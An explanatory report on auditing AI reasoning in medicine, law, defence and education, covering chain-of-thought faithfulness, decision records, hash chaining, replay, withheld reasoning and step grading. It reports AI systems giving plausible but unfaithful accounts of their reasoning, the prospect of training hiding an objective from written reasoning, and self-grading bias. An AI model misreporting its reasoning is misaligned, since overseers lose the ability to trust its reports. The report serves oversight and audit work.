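# Auditing AI reasoning in healthcare, law, defence and education

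## What an audit of AI reasoning has to establish

An audit of AI reasoning checks how an AI system got from a particular case to a particular output, such as a recommended treatment, a draft ruling, a proposed target or a mark on an essay. An accuracy test, by contrast, measures only how often the outputs are right. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of language models in medicine, separates the reasoning outcome (reaching a conclusion) from reasoning behaviour (the flow of logic that leads there), and notes that most work on such models considers only the outcome. An auditor wants to recover the reasoning path, which is the sequence of evidence, rules and inferences that leads from a case to the system's output. The auditor usually gets written reasoning, the text in which a model sets out its steps or reasons, which researchers often call chain of thought.

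Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise on prescriptions. The model recommends amoxicillin for a four-year-old with pneumonia and gives five reasons: the X-ray and fever fit a bacterial infection; amoxicillin works against the most likely bacterium; the chart lists no penicillin allergy; the child's kidneys are normal, so the usual dose is safe; and tetracycline, another antibiotic, is unsuitable for children under eight. A paediatrician would agree with all five. But the file also contains a letter in which the family doctor suggested amoxicillin, and none of the reasons mentions it. The model's stated reasons would be the same whether it based the recommendation on the chart or on the letter.

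### Generated reasons and executed rules

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The five reasons come out of this loop, and so does the word "amoxicillin". Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, put it formally. If $x$ is the prompt and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the successive written steps, the model produces step $a_t$ from the state

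$$s_t = x \circ a_1 \circ \dots \circ a_{t-1},$$

where $\circ$ joins pieces of text end to end. Everything in $s_t$ is text. The work of turning $s_t$ into the next token happens in the model's internal activations, which are long lists of numbers, and nothing in the procedure copies that work into the text. So the written reasoning is more output. It isn't a log.

Written reasoning can influence a model's answer without faithfully explaining how the model reached it. If a model names a drug first and gives its reasons afterwards, those reasons can't have influenced the choice. If the reasons come first, the model uses them as input when it names the drug. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer, but not a faithful explanation of the computation behind it.

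Reading the text doesn't reveal which steps did the work, either. Du and colleagues took a model's solution to a geometry problem and had the model finish it many times over from each step, to see how often it reached the same final answer. At one point the model had written that it might have made an error in the problem setup. That sentence left the probability of the final answer where it was. Later the model wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page. (Du and colleagues worked mostly with small models and mathematics problems, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a hospital.)

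Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, suggest a reason why a model's written reasoning may not match its computation. A model asked for 24 ÷ 3 may recall a memorised answer, use the eight times table and compute the division, all in parallel. A written explanation is sequential, so it can follow at most one of these routes. They concede that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models.

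Older programs kept a log of the steps they executed. Researchers at Stanford built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics, and stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One rule concludes, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria* if it is gram-negative and round. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the program accounted for its conclusions. As it ran, it built a "history tree" with a node for each goal, listing the rules it had tried and why any had failed. When MYCIN asked whether an infection had begun in hospital, the doctor could type WHY to see the goal it was pursuing and the rule that needed the answer. The doctor could also type HOW about a finding to see which rules had produced it, or which of the doctor's own answers had supplied it. These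 explanations were English translations of steps the program had executed, and for a program like this the executed rules are the reasoning path.

Even a complete log of the rules a system used can leave out the reasons for them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes trying to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and finding that the program couldn't justify them. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight but doesn't include the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also tried its rules in the order they were entered, so the real reason it considered one thing before another was often just a rule number. The log shows which rule ran, but someone still has to check the rule against medical knowledge.

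### Sound, faithful, plausible

Written reasoning is sound when each step is true to its source and follows by the standards of the field. It is faithful when the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output. It is plausible when it convinces a reader, whether or not it is sound or faithful. The distinction between faithful and plausible reasoning draws heavily on *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). In one of the paper's examples, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. Jacovi and Goldberg write that it may be the worst case if the explanation is plausible but not faithful and the judge takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

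A model can give sound reasoning that does not faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model relied partly on an internal lookup for sums of "something near 36" and "something near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a valid method but leaves out the lookup.

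An explanation can also be faithful but unsound. If whoever entered MYCIN's tetracycline rule had typed the age limit as 18 instead of 8, the program would have refused the drug to a fifteen-year-old and accurately printed the mistaken rule it had used.

The literature doesn't use these words consistently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) warns that research on fabricated content often uses "faithfulness" to mean fidelity to the user's input, which is closer to soundness as defined here. Barez and colleagues count soundness among the conditions for a faithful explanation, but grant that it isn't a strict condition because a model can reason badly. It is better for an auditor to keep the two separate because they require different evidence. An auditor can check soundness against a chart and a formulary, but testing faithfulness requires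 an experiment on the model.

Researchers disagree about whether omissions make an explanation unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any explanation in words compresses what happened, so a model that fails to mention an influence may be giving an incomplete account rather than an unfaithful one. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to include all the causally important factors, but not every internal computation. The two positions nearly agree in the hospital case. If the family doctor's letter made no difference to the choice of drug, leaving it out is harmless compression. If the model would have recommended something else without the letter, the five reasons the doctor reads omit the one that changed the recommendation, whether the account is called incomplete or unfaithful.

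A model's stated reasons are a guide to what it will do when the facts change only if they are faithful, meaning that the model actually used them. A model that follows referral letters, for example, will follow a bad letter as readily as a good one. Some researchers think an explanation from textbook medicine has value even when the model copied its diagnosis from similar cases in its training data, because the doctor can use the explanation to verify the diagnosis. That seems right for the patient in question, since sound reasons support that recommendation, but they don't show how the model will handle the next patient.

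People also rationalise, so it is fair to ask why a model should meet a standard that doctors don't. Barez and colleagues give three reasons: in critical fields we can cross-examine people against documents and licences, training can teach a model to keep an objective out of its text, and it is permissible to inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts. The first reason looks weaker than the other two, since a hospital can also check the soundness of a model's reasons against the chart.

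### Four questions, and what would count as failure

An audit then comes down to four questions. Each needs a result, named in advance, that would count as failing.

1. Is the record complete and authentic? The decision record is everything the hospital keeps about one decision: inputs, model version, sources retrieved, written reasoning, output and what the staff did. The record fails if the referral letter is missing from it, if it names the wrong version of the model, or if the stored reasoning differs from what the doctor read.
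2. Are the steps sound? They fail if the chart does list a penicillin allergy, or if the dose doesn't follow from the child's weight.
3. Did the stated reasons produce the answer? Here the auditor runs a perturbation test, changing one part of the input or the written reasoning and observing what happens to the output. The reasons fail if deleting the unmentioned letter changes the drug. They also fail if the auditor adds a penicillin allergy to the chart and the model goes on recommending amoxicillin.
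4. Can a reviewer use the reasons to catch errors? The reviewer is whoever must accept, correct or reject the output, in this case the paediatrician. The auditor mixes wrong recommendations in with right ones. The reasons fail if doctors who read them catch no more of the wrong ones than doctors who see only the name of the drug.

A claim of transparency is testable only if some result could contradict it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) requires that any check of an explanation be able to refute it. The paper cites work by Adebayo and colleagues on explanation methods that give the same output even after the model's weights are randomised. Such a method cannot be explaining anything about the model, however sensible its output looks. Untested claims are still common. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to sort 1,000 recent papers on chain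 of thought. They found that 217 based methods or safety arguments on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

A null result does not always mean that an explanation is unfaithful, though. Suppose the auditor changes the child's age to twelve, which removes the objection to tetracycline, and the model still recommends amoxicillin. The other four reasons may be enough without it. An answer is overdetermined when several reasons each suffice for it, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and want researchers to ask when one is faithful enough to use for a given task or kind of input. No single test measures faithfulness directly. The tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, as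 *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and their results can differ between tasks and models. An auditor who reports that a model "is faithful" should name the test, the cases and the threshold used.

Explanations can help doctors do better without being true of the model, so answering the fourth question does not answer the third. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains each answer by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the better-looking explanations and their performance improves, yet the highlights never reflect what drove the answer. Nor does answering the third question answer the fourth, because a faithful explanation can be too long or too technical for any doctor on a ward to use.

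### Who is asking

How much an audit has to establish depends on why someone is asking for it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that measures transparency separately for each audience, on a scale from 0 to 5. The audiences are users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. The finished standard still has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*.

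The paediatrician is a user with only minutes to spare, so she needs steps she can check against the chart. For users of robots, the draft includes a "why did you just do that?" function and, one level higher, a "what would you do if…?" function. With a language model, the second may be more useful than the first if the system answers by rerunning the case with the allergy added. The doctor then gets a small perturbation test instead of another paragraph of generated text.

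The child's parents fit the scheme less well because they don't operate the system but are more than bystanders. The levels that Winfield and colleagues describe for the public cover whether a machine identifies itself as a machine and what data it collects. People affected by a decision also want to know which facts about them were used, whether those facts are correct and how to contest the result. In some settings, the law entitles them to an explanation.

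Certifiers need evidence of how the developer tested the system. At the higher levels, they also need enough material to repeat the tests, including information on where the training data came from. For them, the third and fourth questions are about rates over many cases, so an explanation of one prescription is of little use to a regulator.

The investigator who arrives after a child has had a severe reaction is again examining a single case, and needs the most detail about it. The draft's levels for investigators start with a recording of the situation around the accident, then add a time-stamped log of inputs, commands and outputs, then the system's high-level decisions in a standard format, and at level 4 the reasons for those decisions. For MYCIN, level 4 would be the history tree. For a language model, the easiest reasons to store are its written reasoning. A hospital could claim to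 meet level 4 that way without answering the third question, even though the draft defines transparency as honest information relevant to the causes of a decision. To go further, the investigator has to rerun the case, which is possible only if the hospital has kept the letter, the chart as it stood that day and the exact version of the model.

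## Obtaining and preserving the decision record

Suppose the four-year-old has a severe reaction to the amoxicillin, and two months later an investigator opens the file. On the day of the prescription, the hospital's system read the child's chart, fetched the family doctor's letter and an antibiotic guideline, and sent the child's weight to a dose calculator. It then showed the paediatrician a drug, a dose and five reasons. The investigator can check only what the hospital kept, and each missing field leaves a different question unanswered.

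| Field | What the hospital keeps | Question nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The chart as it stood when the model ran | Did the chart already list a penicillin allergy, or did someone add it after the reaction? |
| Prompt | The instructions the software sent along with the chart | Did the hospital's own instructions tell the model to follow the referring doctor? |
| Model version and settings | The exact version and how much reasoning it was set to do | Is the model the investigator tests today the one that gave the advice? |
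| Retrieved documents | The letter, and the guideline in the edition the system fetched | Did the letter reach the model at all? |
| Tool calls | The weight sent to the dose calculator and the dose that came back | Did a wrong dose start with the calculator or with the weight it received? |
| Written reasoning | The text in which the model set out its steps | What reasons did the model give at the time? |
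| Output | The recommendation exactly as the model produced it | Did the model get the dose wrong, or did other software change it on the way to the screen? |
| What the reviewer saw | The screen, including anything folded away behind a click | Could the paediatrician have noticed that the reasons left out the letter? |
| What the reviewer did | Acceptance, edit or rejection, with name and time | Did the paediatrician choose this dose or let it through? |

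Ordinary business logs cover little of the decision record. Piernot writes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, published in November 2026 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that companies often log what goes into and comes out of an AI service, but not the model version, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the configuration. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which shows that a user approved something at a certain time, from a decision trail, which also shows what evidence the user had. In its hiring example, a recruiter who makes the final decision may have read only a summary and a score, so a log of the approval doesn't show what the recruiter knew about the candidate.

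The record should also include settings left at their defaults. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a developer guide, GPT-5.5 defaults to "medium" reasoning effort, and defaults vary by model. If the hospital doesn't record the effort level, the investigator has to find out what the default was on the day of the decision.

### Showing that nobody altered the record

The investigator also needs to know that nobody altered the file after the reaction. Hash chaining makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change produces a completely different code. With the widely used function SHA-256, "hello" gives a code beginning 2cf24dba and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

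The hospital can build a chain from these codes as follows, where $H$ is the hash function and $\circ$ again means joining text end to end.

1. When the paediatrician signs off, the software computes a code for the whole record $r_i$, namely $d_i = H(r_i)$.
2. It joins this code to the previous link of the chain and hashes the two together: $h_i = H(h_{i-1} \circ d_i)$.
3. Every night the hospital sends the newest link to someone it doesn't control, such as a regulator or a timestamping service.
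4. The investigator recomputes all the links from the stored records and compares the last one with the copy held outside.

Suppose the regulator holds a copy of link 100, and someone later deletes the allergy from record 40. This changes the code $d_{40}$, and therefore $h_{40}$. Each link feeds into the next, so the sixty links after $h_{40}$ change too. The culprit could recompute all of them in the hospital's own database, but the new link 100 would not match the regulator's copy. This is why the hospital has to send the regulator a copy.

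If the links match, the records are the ones the hospital had when it sent that link, but they may still be wrong or incomplete. The links would match even if a nurse had typed the child's weight as 61 kg instead of 16, the software had never saved the family doctor's letter, or someone had edited the record before the software hashed it. They would also match if some decisions had never entered the chain. To check for missing decisions, the investigator could compare the number of records with the number of prescriptions in the pharmacy's system.

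### Running the case again

Even if the record is perfect, an auditor who sends the same input to the same model may not get the amoxicillin recommendation again. The software usually picks each token partly at random. A hosted model (one that runs on the developer's servers) also shares its hardware with other customers' requests, which can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Such a difference changes the output only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token differs, the model continues from a different text.

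Developers also update and replace hosted models. Piernot warns that a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn, and even an unchanged model can give different answers once its inputs and surrounding software have changed. For example, the hospital may have loaded a new edition of the antibiotic guideline.

One replay with a different answer proves very little, but a hundred replays are more informative. If the model recommends amoxicillin in 97 of them, the original advice was its usual answer to this case. If it never recommends amoxicillin, either the original advice was a rare output or something in the system has changed since. A model that gives amoxicillin with probability $p$ has a $(1-p)^{100}$ chance of never giving it in 100 independent runs, which is below 5% when $p$ is above about 3%. A version name in the record helps the investigator tell the two explanations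 apart, provided the developer still offers that version.

Other parts of the system give exactly the same result when replayed. A dose calculator is ordinary software, so the same version given the same weight should return the same dose. But a replay can't recover the model's original written reasoning, because the model writes a new text each time, so that reasoning is lost unless the hospital saved it on the day.

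### Reasoning that the developer withholds

Written reasoning is also the part of the decision record that a hospital may be unable to obtain. Current models typically write a long working text before they answer. The hospital receives the full answer, which includes the five reasons the paediatrician reads, but none of the three big American developers gives customers of its hosted models the working text as standard.

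According to the June 2026 version of its guide, OpenAI doesn't expose the raw reasoning. Customers can request a summary, though they may have to verify their organisation first. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model generated are reasoning tokens. The customer pays for these and can see how many there were, but can't read them.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, documentation from November 2026, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the summary field is empty unless the customer turns it on. Anthropic also warns that several models might refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the answer. An earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic's *extended thinking* from October 2025, told customers who needed the full text from Claude 4 models "in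 rare cases" to contact the sales team.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking* (June 2026), the interface returns only the final output by default, with summaries as an option. Google Cloud's *Thinking* (August 2026), the documentation for business customers, could mislead a hospital's purchasing office because it first offers a view of the "full thinking process" in Google's Agent Studio but later calls what the studio shows a summary.

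Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the text is "preventing misuse". OpenAI gives "safety" as its reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide that discusses its earlier o3 and o4-mini models. Google describes the arrangement without giving a reason. There may be good grounds for it, but these explanations are too brief for a hospital to weigh against its own need for evidence.

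Some of the tests an auditor wants to run don't work well with only a summary of the working text. If the summary of the amoxicillin case doesn't mention the family doctor's letter, the investigator can't tell whether the working text also omitted it or only the summary did. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but an auditor can't check that for a given case without the original. To restart the model from the middle of its reasoning, as Du and colleagues did with the geometry problem, an auditor also needs the exact text up to that point.

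Auditors also need to interpret empty fields carefully. On Anthropic's newer models, an empty reasoning block can mean that the hospital never turned summaries on, while a missing block can mean that the model answered without reasoning first. With Google, an empty summary can also mean that the request was too simple for the model to reason much. A hospital that stores its display settings with each record can rule out some of these explanations.

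All three developers can return an encrypted version of the model's reasoning, which the customer sends back so that the model can continue its reasoning in a longer exchange. Anthropic describes this as a copy of the full reasoning, and OpenAI as the reasoning tokens themselves. Google describes it more vaguely as a representation of the model's "internal reasoning state". The hospital can't read any of these versions, but it can store the encrypted text and include it in the hash chain. If the developer later agrees to decrypt the text, or a court orders it to, the hospital could use the chain to show that this was the text it received at the time.

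The surest way to get the working text is to use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the full text from the company's open-weight models, and says its hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". A hospital that runs an open-weight model can also freeze the version and replay old cases without depending on a developer. But it must run and secure the model itself, and check that the model is good enough for the job.

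### Who has to explain, and who holds the evidence

The child's parents will put their questions to the hospital, in some cases with a legal right to an explanation, but the hospital may have only part of the answer. Its own systems hold the chart and the record of what the paediatrician did. The company that sold it the prescribing software may hold the prompt and the list of retrieved documents. If anyone still has the raw reasoning, it is the model's developer. Piernot finds that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. In defence, classification further limits who may open the record. A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract, when it can ask for exact version names, notice of changes, copies of the prompts and a promise of access after an accident.

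The EU's AI Act puts part of this into law for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI for marking students' work and for helping judges apply the law. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention written reasoning.

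Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. These duties cover only logs under the organisation's control. If the prompt is stored on the software company's servers, Article 26 doesn't require the hospital to retrieve it.

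None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as marking students' work or assisting courts. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

Six months may be far too short for medicine. If the model had wrongly recommended tetracycline for the four-year-old, the stained permanent teeth might not appear for years. The Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so six months is a minimum, and a hospital could reasonably keep such logs for as long as it keeps the child's medical file.

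But the longer a hospital keeps the record, the greater the risk to privacy. The file contains a child's medical history, a letter about the family and a detailed account of how one paediatrician behaved on one afternoon. EU data protection law allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. Some privacy measures also destroy evidence. OpenAI customers who enrol in "zero data retention" must request the encrypted reasoning with every call if they want to keep it. If a hospital enrols and forgets to request the reasoning, there may be no copy of it.

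Hash chaining can still work after records are deleted. The links depend only on the codes $d_i$, so the hospital can delete an old record, keep its code and still verify the rest of the chain. However, anybody who can guess what a deleted record contained can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the result with the code. To prevent this, the software adds a long random string $k_i$ to the record before hashing, so that $d_i = H(k_i \circ r_i)$, and deletes the string along with the record. The remaining code shows that a record existed, but nobody can audit the decision any more.

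### Two proposed formats

Most hospitals would rather adopt a standard format than design their own. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes one that sets out the argument for an AI system's action, while *From Consumption to Reflection* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that documents how a person thought about the system's output.

TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) treats a decision as a set of claims, each with its own record. The record's fields include the type of claim, its premises and unstated assumptions, the evidence and its credibility, the objections, and a verdict with a note of what is missing. The system may not save a memory or approve a plan until it has a record with a verdict. Nobody may overwrite a record, and corrections are added as linked revisions. Someone could still break that rule, so an auditor would still want a hash chain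 to make tampering detectable.

Chang and Chang illustrate the format with a flood rescue. A prediction model gives a boat a 0.92 chance of success by the northern channel, but other figures in the record show that the situation is unlike those in which the model's forecasts are reliable. The verdict is to defer, and the record lists the missing evidence, a current view of the channel. After a drone finds debris there, the revised verdict rejects the northern route, and a separate record approves a southern one. In the hospital, if the chart had no entry about allergies, the verdict on the claim that amoxicillin is safe for this child would also be to defer, and the record would list the allergy information as missing.

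The weak point of a TRACE record is that any program may write it, including a language model in a single call, so the record could be a tidy argument that the prescribing model never used. Chang and Chang want the reasons in a record to be "faithful", meaning that an outsider could rebuild the verdict from the record and that removing decisive evidence would change the verdict. A record could meet both conditions without showing what made the prescribing model choose amoxicillin. They also concede that their automatic checks "verify field consistency, not field truth".

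Rosenbacke and colleagues start from the view that a model's step-by-step text is a story written after the fact. That is too strong as a general claim, since reasoning written before an answer can influence it. Their Auditable Reasoning Trace is a timestamped record of how the user framed the question, what the model produced, how the user reflected on it and what the user finally judged. In high-stakes work, the software prompts the reflection with five steps. Users consider whether they are under time pressure, what evidence would prove the interpretation wrong, whether they would make the same judgment after a delay of perhaps 15 minutes and whether their reasoning would pass a colleague's review. Last, they write down the expected outcome and compare it with the real one after 30 days.

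In the amoxicillin case, such a trace would give the investigator a much better idea of what the paediatrician was thinking. But its four parts don't include the model version or the retrieved documents, so it couldn't show whether the letter had reached the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues say their traces satisfy emerging requirements under the AI Act. That seems doubtful for Article 12, which requires automatic logs of events, because much of the trace consists of answers a user can skip. A fifteen-minute pause would also be hard to fit in on a busy ward.

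Neither proposal comes with evidence from use. Chang and Chang state that the figures in their flood example are invented, and they leave evaluation to future work. Their main planned experiment would run two identical AI agents on the same tasks for several weeks, but require only one to write a record before saving anything to memory. If that agent doesn't make fewer errors, they write, the format is "an archive, not an instrument". Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal still needs large-scale testing and suggest pilots in clinical diagnosis and contract review. The clinical pilot would measure whether doctors accept fewer plausible but false outputs and whether the traces are complete enough for an audit.

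## Checking each written step against its sources and rules

Once the auditor has the decision record, they check whether the written reasoning is sound. They split it into separate claims, sort the claims by kind and check each kind differently. The CHA2DS2-VASc score is a convenient example. Doctors use it to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, hypertension (high blood pressure), diabetes, vascular disease, being female and being aged 65 to 74. It gives two points each for an earlier stroke and being 75 or older.

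Suppose a model reads the notes of a 72-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation. It writes that she gets one point each for age, sex, hypertension and diabetes, for a total of 4, and should therefore take an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents clots. This reasoning contains four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Kind | How the auditor checks it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has hypertension | Fact from the case | Find the passage in her notes that supports it | Whether the notes are right |
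| The score gives one point for ages 65 to 74 | Cited authority | Look it up in the current guideline | Whether the score suits this patient |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | Rule application | Run a program | Whether the four inputs are true |
| Preventing a stroke is worth the risk of bleeding | Judgement | Ask a clinician | Whether another clinician would agree |

The model's output goes from "4" to "therefore" without stating the last claim, so the auditor has to supply that claim before anyone can check it.

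A program can verify the sum, but not whether the notes support the diagnosis of hypertension. Suppose the notes never mention hypertension but list bisoprolol, a drug that lowers blood pressure. Doctors also prescribe bisoprolol to slow the heart in atrial fibrillation, so the prescription is weak evidence that she has hypertension. The program would confirm her score of 4 even if she didn't have hypertension and the correct score was 3.

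### Splitting the reasoning

A model can reach the correct score through incorrect steps. In *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a network of programs, language models and people that checks pieces of a model's reasoning, and they illustrate the need for it with the same stroke score. Their example is a 58-year-old man with hypertension and diabetes, whose correct score is 2. They show two pieces of written reasoning that reach this score, but only one applies every rule correctly. The other compares the man's weight with the age limit of 75, then switches to his creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function. It also skips the rule for ages 65 to 74 and infers hypertension from the creatinine, although the notes state the diagnosis. (Huang and colleagues count a fourth error, dealing with vascular disease and sex in one step, but that seems harmless.) The same errors would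 give the 72-year-old woman the wrong score. Skipping the age rule would lower her score to 3, and she would also lose the point for hypertension if her creatinine is normal.

The system sorts the pieces into five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check operations such as sums, language models check the easy and medium steps, and people check the hard ones.

Where the auditor cuts the text affects how well the audit works. In an earlier version of *TRUST*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 doctoral students in computer science to audit solutions to ten school maths problems. They measured the results with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught. The students working without the system scored 0.77. Students, programs and language models together scored 0.89 when the pieces followed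 the logical structure of the solution, but only 0.40 when the software cut the text at random or after a fixed number of sentences. Most of the single language models that read the whole solution scored 0.50. Ten problems are far too few to settle the matter, but the result is plausible, because nobody can check a step such as "so she gets one point for this" without the sentence before it.

Errors also add up over a long argument. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

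$$0.98^{10} \approx 0.82.$$

If errors were independent, each step in a ten-step argument would have to be right about 99.5% of the time for a 95% chance that all ten are right. Real errors are rarely independent, since one misread age can spoil several later steps. If each step is right 98% of the time, the chance that all ten are right can be anywhere from 80%, if no two errors ever fall in the same argument, to 98%, if errors always occur together. Assuming independence gives about 82%, which is close to the worst case.

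### Looking up the sources

To check a fact from the case, the auditor compares the claim with the relevant document and decides whether the document supports it, contradicts it or doesn't settle it. The auditor checks a cited authority the same way, but first confirms that it exists, since models sometimes invent court cases. The result can also depend on the edition. The European Society of Cardiology dropped the point for being female in its 2024 guidelines, so the woman scores 3 under those.

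A lookup can go wrong even when the passage is there. A program that searches a patient's notes for "hypertension" will match "family history of hypertension" and "hypertension?", though neither confirms that the patient has it. The notes may also be wrong, if a doctor copied an old diagnosis forward without checking it.

Language models can do some of this work, with mixed results. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested open-weight models on two such tasks. On average, the models reached the right verdict 82% of the time when checking a claim against evidence, but 41% of the time when checking a statement against a table of data, or 49% if they first wrote a database query. The lower figures are a concern because medical records contain many tables of test results. Many of the models were small, however, and current hosted models probably do better.

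### Grading the steps

Many steps can't be checked by looking up a fact or redoing a calculation. For example, "Her swollen legs point to heart failure" is a medical inference, so someone who knows medicine has to grade it. The grader reads the case and the reasoning and marks each step right or wrong.

Experts don't always mark a step the same way. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), doctors independently marked 5,763 steps and agreed on 84.7% of them. Their kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

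Adding more reviewers doesn't automatically fix this. In one example, Huang and colleagues have five people vote on a step, and at least four must vote correctly. An honest reviewer errs 30% of the time, and one reviewer in ten is malicious and always votes wrongly. They report that about 84.7% of sound steps would pass (the match with the doctors' figure is a coincidence). But each vote is correct with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$, so their own formula gives

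$$5 \times 0.63^4 \times 0.37 + 0.63^5 \approx 0.39.$$

Such a panel would turn away most of the sound steps it saw.

Checking steps with a second language model is cheaper than using a panel. One option is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of an answer instead of the answer as a whole. It reads the case and the reasoning up to the end of a step and estimates the probability that the step is correct. An auditor can then flag every step that scores below a threshold such as 0.5.

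Developers mostly use these scores to train other models or to choose between answers. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards a medical model for steps that satisfy a rubric better than alternative steps in a similar situation, so a step can earn a reward for being the best of a bad group. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) describes Med-PRM, which compares each step with clinical guidelines to select the best reasoning. The paper also criticises other methods for merging the step scores into one reward for the whole answer. An auditor should avoid merging them too, because if nine steps score 0.99 and the tenth scores 0.05, the average is still about 0.90.

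Zheng and colleagues measured how well such graders work in medicine. They took correct solutions to medical questions and had language models insert errors of 14 kinds, such as an invented test result or a missing safety check, which 86 doctors then reviewed. In one example, the reasoning invents a blood test result at step 5, relies on it in steps 8 and 9, and still reaches the correct diagnosis. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one flawed solution. Their main measure averages two F1 scores, one for spotting wrong steps and one for recognising right ones:

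$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{cor}}.$$

About four-fifths of the steps are correct, so a grader that approved everything would score roughly 45%. Zheng and colleagues prompted 20 models to grade the steps. The open-source models averaged about 54%, not far above the score for approving everything, and the best of the 20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored 75.4%. The team also trained a small process reward model, which scored 86.6% and identified the first wrong step in 89.0% of cases.

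The small model may perform worse on a hospital ward. It was trained and tested on the same kind of inserted errors, and a model's natural mistakes may look different. Zheng and colleagues also accepted a doctor's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and excluded 1,600 cases that failed this vote. Some of those may be cases where the doctor saw something the models missed.

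Wrong steps should also be rarer in practice than in the test, which makes alarms less reliable. Suppose a grader catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. About 80% of its alarms are correct if a fifth of all steps are wrong, but only about 25% are correct if 2% of steps are wrong. A busy doctor may soon stop reading alarms that are usually false.

The trained grader was weakest on omissions. It missed nearly half of the errors in which a necessary earlier step was absent and about a third of those involving a missing safety check. This may be because an omission leaves no sentence to mark as wrong. When a task has fixed rules, a program can check that the reasoning covers all of them, which would have caught the skipped age rule. This doesn't work for an open-ended diagnosis, because nobody can list everything the reasoning should cover.

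The auditor should also avoid using a model to grade its own reasoning. When Huang and colleagues had the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B grade its own reasoning and another model's, its approval rate was 44 percentage points higher for its own. Their voting system removed this bias but reached only 34.1% accuracy on that test, compared with 60.9% for GPT-OSS-20B working alone.

### Translating the reasoning into logic

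Some steps can go to a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of formulas. The auditor, or a language model, first translates the facts and rules. The age rules of the stroke score become

$$65 \le \text{age} \le 74 \Rightarrow \text{points} = 1, \qquad \text{age} \ge 75 \Rightarrow \text{points} = 2.$$

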